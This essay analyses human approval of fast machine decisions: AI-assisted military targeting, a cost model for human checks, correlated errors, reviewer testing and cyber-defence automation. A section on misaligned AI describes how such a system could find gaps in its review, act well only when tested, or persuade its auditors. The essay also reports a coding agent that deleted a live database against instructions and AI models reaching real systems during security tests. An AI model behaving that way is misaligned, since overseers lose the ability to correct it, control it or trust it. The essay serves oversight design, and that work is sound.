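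Stale data is another possible cause. If an old record listed a building as part of a military base and the building later became a school, a person working from that record could make the same mistake without any AI. AI could still make the mistake more likely by retrieving the record faster than anyone could compare it with recent images, or by presenting it in a confidently worded summary without a date. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the record used to nominate the target, its date, what the software added, and what the reviewers opened before they approved the strike.

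Human approval is the third uncertainty. Hegseth's general assurance implies that a person approved the strike on Minab, and if so, the approval did not prevent it. The approver was not necessarily careless, since a reviewer with only an out-of-date file might have had no reason to object. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that, months later, Democratic lawmakers were still pressing defence officials about whether weak governance of AI had led to faulty operations.

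### What an approval button can't show

On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In their view, an approval button does not show that the person pressing it has control.

The argument is sound up to a point, because a log records the same approval whether the reviewer clicked after 20 seconds or 20 minutes. A more useful log would record how long the reviewer had the file open, which original images or reports they looked at, and whether they ever sent a target back. Even then, a low rejection rate might mean only that the nominations were good, the same ambiguity that limits Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility. The testimony is a reason to demand such evidence, but it does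 not establish that US reviewers were only ratifying Maven's nominations.

Human approval also depends on how many people check the targets. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Hegseth has overseen the dismantling of efforts to reduce civilian harm. If those cuts removed people who reviewed targets or kept lists of protected buildings, the remaining staff would have had less time and information for each decision while the number of targets rose.

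### The military case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to want a faster process. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told CNN that AI is forcing commanders to move from observing to acting much faster, and the side that acts first has an advantage. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive off during a long review, and people on the reviewer's own side may die because of the delay. Enemies are also automating, so a military that keeps its old pace may lose battles it could have won.

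Some of the time that AI saves previously went to clerical work rather than judgement, such as copying a detection between nine systems. This work does not make a strike more lawful, and a person tired from doing it may judge worse. If Maven saves an hour of it, commanders can choose to use part of that hour for the review or all of it to strike more targets.

The argument from speed is much weaker for a fixed target such as a command building, which will probably be there tomorrow, than for a launcher that may be gone in ten minutes. Striking many fixed targets in the first hours of a war can still be valuable, because the enemy has not yet moved its people and equipment or prepared its defences. But this reason for speed applies to the opening of a war, and commanders can review those targets in the months beforehand.

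Gary Corn, who once helped advise the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on the law, compared the current approach to sprinting with scissors. War on the Rocks accepts that Western militaries must match their rivals' capabilities, but argues that restraint is also a military asset because it holds alliances together and keeps voters willing to support a war. Even a lawful strike can damage alliances and public support if it kills civilians.

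### Using AI to strengthen the review

War on the Rocks argues that militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at this speed and should use the same technology to redesign it. AI could show a commander relevant precedents, warn that an ally would object to a strike, or explain what a damage estimate means. More ambitiously, a second system could act as a "red team" and look for legal, ethical or strategic reasons to reject each target. The article also recommends that allied governments agree now, before the systems are fully integrated, on which judgements must remain human.

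A red team could help reviewers give more time to doubtful targets. Ten reviewers working 12 hours each could spend 7.2 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. If a red team raised doubts about 100 of the targets, the reviewers could spend 36 minutes on each of those and still have 4 minutes for each of the others. Commanders might be tempted to drop the 4-minute reviews, and then no reviewer would look at a bad target that the red team had missed.

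The article reports no trial results and acknowledges several difficulties. Questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. People may defer to the red team as readily as to the system that nominated the target. Investigators must also be able to trace how a target got on the list. After a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, which gave the military something to correct. Such a reconstruction is much harder if nobody can trace the steps a system took to nominate a target.

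A red team would also need its own information. If it relied on the same outdated record as the targeting system, both would probably mistake a school for a barracks, and the commander would learn nothing new from their agreement. With recent satellite images, or a current list of schools and hospitals from a separate source, the red team might catch the targeting system's mistake.

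## When does a human check improve a fast decision?

A human reviewer or second AI system that catches a machine's bad targets may also block good ones, and every review takes time. A short calculation shows which facts matter most in a dispute about human approval.

### The cost condition

Suppose a machine proposes actions, and a person can stop or allow each one. The machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The person stops a share *c* of the wrong actions and a share *f* of the right ones. The loss is *L* when a wrong action goes ahead and *M* when the person stops a right one, and the delay adds a loss of *D* to every decision.

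Without the check, the average loss per decision is e × L. With it, the loss is e × (1 − c) × L for the errors the person misses, plus the costs of wrong stops and delay. The check therefore lowers the average loss if

e × c × L > (1 − e) × f × M + D.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used the same kind of reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They considered how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how serious those mistakes are, and how common failures are.

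The numbers in the table are invented. In the first row, the machine errs in 1% of cases, the person wrongly stops 5% of correct actions, *L* is 100, *M* is 5 and *D* is 0.1. Each of the other rows changes only what its first column describes.

| Situation | Gain from errors caught | Cost of wrong stops and delay | Does the check help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person catches 60% of errors | 0.60 | 0.35 | Yes |
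| Person catches 20% | 0.20 | 0.35 | No |
| Person catches 60%, but delay costs 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | No |
| Person catches 60%, but the machine errs once in 1,000 cases | 0.06 | 0.35 | No |
| Person stops everything | 1.00 | 5.05 | No |

With the first row's costs, the person has to catch about 35% of errors for the check to break even. A more reliable machine makes the check less valuable, as in the fourth row, unless errors are costly enough to make up for it. If a wrong action in that row cost 10,000 instead of 100, the gain would be 6, and the check would easily be worth having.

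The last row shows why a high catch rate alone means little. A checker who rejects everything catches every error (*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, 2026). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a milder version of this problem when AI systems reviewed work, half of it flawed. Giving the reviewers a detailed record of how the work was done cut their misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. The change was worthwhile only if a miss was at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 1% of the work had been flawed, with the same rates, a miss would have had to be about 1,500 times as harmful.

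A person does not need to check every decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every item, because errors and reviews differ in cost. Suppose the machine errs in 0.1% of 900 easy cases and 9.1% of 100 hard ones, which is still 1% overall. With the costs in the first row, checking all 1,000 cases saves about 250 units, while checking only the hard ones saves about 510. Checking only the hard cases works only if the machine can identify them. MCAS, the 737 MAX software that relied on a single faulty sensor, could not detect that the reading was unreliable.

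### When the same thing misleads the person and the machine

A designer could easily overestimate *c* by measuring it on the wrong errors. Suppose half of all decisions happen in clear weather and half in fog, and that fog makes the job harder for both the person and the machine.

| | Machine errs | Person misses an error |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.2% | 10% |
| Fog | 1.8% | 70% |
| Average | 1% | 40% |

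In every 1,000 decisions, 6.4 errors get past the person, rather than the 4 you would get by multiplying the averages. Most of the machine's errors happen in fog, when the person is least likely to notice them, so the person catches 36% of all its errors instead of 60%. This reduces the gain from the check to 0.36, barely more than the loss from checking.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes this effect with a formula from research on software reliability. If *b* is the chance that the machine errs in a given situation and *m* is the chance that the checker would miss the error, then

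share of errors that get through = average b × average m + Cov(b, m).

The covariance, Cov(b, m), is positive when situations that are hard for the machine are also hard for the checker. Ghanem proposes measuring this overlap by dividing the checker's miss rate on the machine's errors by the checker's miss rate on errors from another source. In the fog example, the ratio is 64% to 40%, or 1.6. It would be 1 if the checker's errors were independent of the machine's.

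A person and a machine learn in different ways, so their errors may overlap less than those of two similar machines. But Ghanem argues that an organisation can easily destroy this independence by how it arranges the review, for example by showing the person the machine's verdict first. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could judge the aircraft only through the display that had misidentified it.

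### Many machines with the same fault

The cost condition also treats each decision separately, although thousands of cars or drones may run the same software. If an update makes every car misread the same road sign, the errors can happen at the same time, and remote supervisors who could handle one may be unable to handle a thousand. Simultaneous errors may also do more total harm than the same errors spread over time. For example, a city can cope with one stalled ambulance more easily than with all of its ambulances stalling at once.

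Adding more machines as checkers helps less than it seems. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of ten did no better than a single copy. Using models from different developers may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training, so the exact figures are uncertain. Forecasting also differs from spotting an aircraft, so a designer would have to measure how much the models' errors overlap on the task at hand.

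### Deception and accountability

An enemy can look for the cases in which a check fails. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors in 19 out of 20 equally common kinds of case and none in the twentieth. If errors are spread evenly, the reviewer catches about 86% of them. But an enemy who discovers the weakness can make every attack the twentieth kind, and the reviewer will catch none of them. The enemy can also raise *e* by deliberately repeating an input that fools the machine but would occur by chance only once in a million cases.

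A person can give a useful second opinion on images that may have been altered to fool an AI classifier. Ghanem cites evidence that such images measurably affect people only under severe time limits, and even then far less than they affect machines. The human check may be less useful when a decision allows time only for a glance.

The cost condition also leaves out the value of having someone answer for a decision. People who know they will have to justify an action may take more care, and victims may be owed an explanation from someone who had the power to act differently. A supporter of human approval could add this value to the left side of the condition. With a catch rate of 20%, the added value would have to be about 0.15 per decision to make up the shortfall.

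A named approver does not guarantee that value. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, recalls ProPublica's report on Microsoft's "digital escorts", US-based workers who formally made changes to government computer systems on behalf of engineers in China. The escorts often didn't understand the changes, so their approval satisfied a rule but wasn't much of a check. Ghanem would hold accountable a senior owner who decides what the machine may do, and who has time to think about it, instead of the person who presses the button.

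### Why a misaligned AI is harder to check

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. It is harder to check than a machine with random faults, such as a loose wire, because its errors may follow a pattern. It would take harmful actions when they served its goal, and a capable one might learn which actions its reviewers rarely question, finding a gap in the review without an outside enemy's help. If it could also tell a test from real use, it might behave well whenever someone was measuring the reviewers' catch rate.

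An AI system might also argue for its choices. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people to discuss British policy by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had each prepared for about eight hours. In a further experiment, the AI still had a 4.1-point advantage after the debaters had practised against it.

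The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied with about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. People also barely noticed whether the claims were true, as the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of just 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

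Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned AI could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it, but their experiments did not test this. The participants discussed policy for a median of 14 minutes, whereas a trained reviewer may have ten seconds to decide and instruments to consult. The effects on opinion had mostly faded months later, but a reviewer could approve an irreversible action before then.

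The results suggest that a long explanation can be a poor safeguard, since no reviewer could verify 37 claims in seconds. A safer design would show the reviewer the original evidence first and strictly limit the length of the machine's argument. Some risk would remain, because the AI still changed people's minds when its messages were short. The reviewer also needs evidence that the AI didn't select, because even a genuine photograph can mislead if the AI has left out the one taken five minutes later.

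Another AI could review the arguments much faster than a person, but it may miss the first one's mistakes, even if neither AI is trying to deceive. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Ghanem argues that at least the power to halt the system should be kept outside it, because an attacker who has compromised the AI may have compromised every check that depends on it.

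### How to test whether a check is real

The most direct test of a reviewer is to plant known errors in their normal work, with a safeguard that prevents harm if the reviewer approves them. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 90% would catch 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so catching all 29 supports a catch rate above 90% at 95% confidence. If the reviewer misses one, supporting the same claim takes 46 planted errors in total.

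The number of tests a check needs depends on what it has to achieve. It takes 299 successes in a row to support a claim that the reviewer catches more than 99% of errors, but only three to support a rate above about 37%, at which a check might just be worthwhile. These figures hold only if the planted errors resemble real ones and the reviewer can't recognise them. Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, since a reviewer who sees an error every ten minutes will probably look harder than one who sees an error once a month. At one error per 100 decisions, 29 tests take about 2,900 decisions. The testers must also record how often the reviewer stops correct actions, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would pass.

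Reviewers should judge some cases before they see the machine's answer. This shows how well they do alone and whether they notice things the machine misses. In the alien-medicine experiment, answering first took longer when people were under time pressure, so in a fast job it may be practical only in training or for a sample of cases.

**Override accuracy.** A reviewer's override count is a poor measure of whether the overrides were right. The two invented reviewers below each handle 1,000 decisions, 10 of which the machine got wrong. The costs are the same as earlier.

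| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 56 | 56 |
| Errors stopped | 6 | 2 |
| Right actions stopped | 50 | 54 |
| Loss prevented | 600 | 200 |
| Cost of wrong stops and delay | 350 | 370 |

The two reviewers have the same override rate, but only the first does more good than harm. Even the first reviewer's overrides are wrong 89% of the time, which is acceptable here because a wrong action does 20 times as much harm as a wrong stop. Ghanem suggests that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. That suspicion is fair after 10,000 decisions at this error rate, but not after 50, because the machine may have made no mistakes in them.

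**Repeated exposure.** A reviewer who does well on the first day may not do well after six months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance addressed how people's behaviour changes as they use it. The paper proposes assigning people to four groups, which always have the machine's help, never have it, gain it partway through or lose it partway through. Suppose these groups made the following shares of correct decisions on the same day, six months into a trial.

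| Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had help | 80% |
| Got help for the first time today | 88% |
| Had help throughout | 84% |
| Had help until yesterday | 74% |

In this invented example, the machine's help initially adds 8 points, but habit removes 4 of them. People who lose the help also do 6 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests that their own skills have declined. A trial that compared only the second group with the first would miss both problems. Many trials switch the help on and off at random from case to case, which can also mislead because people carry habits from one case to the next. Wang and Baiocchi's design needs more participants, and they tested it with simulations instead of real decision-makers.

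### The cyber-defence case for removing approval

The Cipher Brief argues that human approval can make a defender lose to an attacker who doesn't wait for it. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year in about 2021 and below a month in 2025, and in 2026 it fell below a week and then below a day. The tracker projects that it will fall to one minute by 2028. According to the article, human approval delays the defender without adding safety if the reviewer can't meaningfully check what the machine proposes.

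Machines can already do much of this work. The US research agency DARPA banned human involvement in its 2025 AI Cyber Challenge. Automated systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and produced acceptable patches for 68% of the ones they found. According to Ghanem, they also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws. Attackers are automating too. The Modern War Institute describes an intrusion in which AI did most of the work and people intervened at only a few points.

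Applied to the cost condition, the argument is that *D*, the cost of delay, has become large. With the first set of numbers, a check that catches 60% of errors stops being worthwhile once *D* exceeds about 0.35 per decision. The argument is persuasive when an attacker is already copying files. It is weaker for patches, because if the average attack comes a day after disclosure, a half-hour review uses about 2% of that time. The main problem may be the queue, since two hundred patches a day would need 100 hours of review. A defender could hire more reviewers or review only the riskiest patches, but neither would be enough if the average time from disclosure to attack did fall to a minute.

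Automatic defence can also do damage. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that defenders can't simply copy attackers' use of AI, because they risk breaking the systems they protect. A tool that wrongly cuts off access to a hospital's records could do more harm than the intrusion it was meant to stop. Chismon recommends automating the lowest-risk actions first and says researchers still need to find ways to prove that those actions are low-risk. For example, before an organisation blocks unknown routes, software might analyse its traffic logs to show that it knows every route its clients use.

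Chismon nevertheless expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders, at least for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The case for removing approval therefore rests more on how fast attacks could become than on a measured rise in how often they succeed.

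### Alternatives to approving each decision

When a person can't usefully approve each action, people can still limit what the machine does. The Cipher Brief suggests slowing the system or narrowing its scope until a real review is possible, or admitting that it is autonomous and designing controls for that. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person set the limits in advance and that the machine act alone within them.

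| Alternative | How it reduces harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slower tempo | Gives the person time to catch more errors | The threat may set the pace |
| Narrower operating envelope | Keeps the machine out of situations it handles badly | Someone must deal with the situations outside it |
| Reversible first action | Makes each error cheaper | Some actions can't be undone |
| Automatic stop | Prevents one error from becoming many | Stopping may itself be dangerous |
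| Later audit | Finds patterns and improves later decisions | It comes too late for the first victims |

A reversible first action can make approval unnecessary. In the first example, a wrong action causes a loss of 100. If the machine could undo enough of the damage to reduce that loss to 10, the average loss without a check would be 0.10 per decision, less than the 0.35 loss from the check itself. A defender might block a suspicious connection for ten minutes, after which the block expires unless a person extends it. Ghanem recalls a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite an instruction to change nothing. The company recovered its data from a backup. Small reversible actions can still add up to serious harm, as they did when MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

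Something outside the machine must also enforce its operating envelope. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. Cutting a model's connection to everything except the test systems is therefore a stronger safeguard than writing "test systems only" in its instructions.

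An automatic stop can use a simple rule, such as halting a fleet after three similar failures in an hour. The rule doesn't depend on the cause of the failures, so it can work when neither the machine's software nor its supervisors can identify what went wrong. But the machine has to be safe once stopped, as a parked delivery robot usually is and an aircraft in midair is not.

Audits work best for large numbers of small decisions. If auditors carefully examine 50 out of 1,000 decisions, they have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one error when the machine errs 1% of the time, and over a 99% chance when it errs 10% of the time. Ghanem predicts that auditing a sample and limiting what the machine can do would together catch more errors than asking people to approve a large number of individual actions. This is plausible, but he presents it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

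Ghanem's framework covers software, and he warns that physical systems often can't reverse their actions. The operators of a ship's defences can't undo a missile strike on an airliner, so they depend more on narrow limits on when and where the system can fire, such as a restricted area, a short activation period and a ban on firing along known civilian routes. For a planned strike on a fixed target, slowing the decision down is usually the better alternative.
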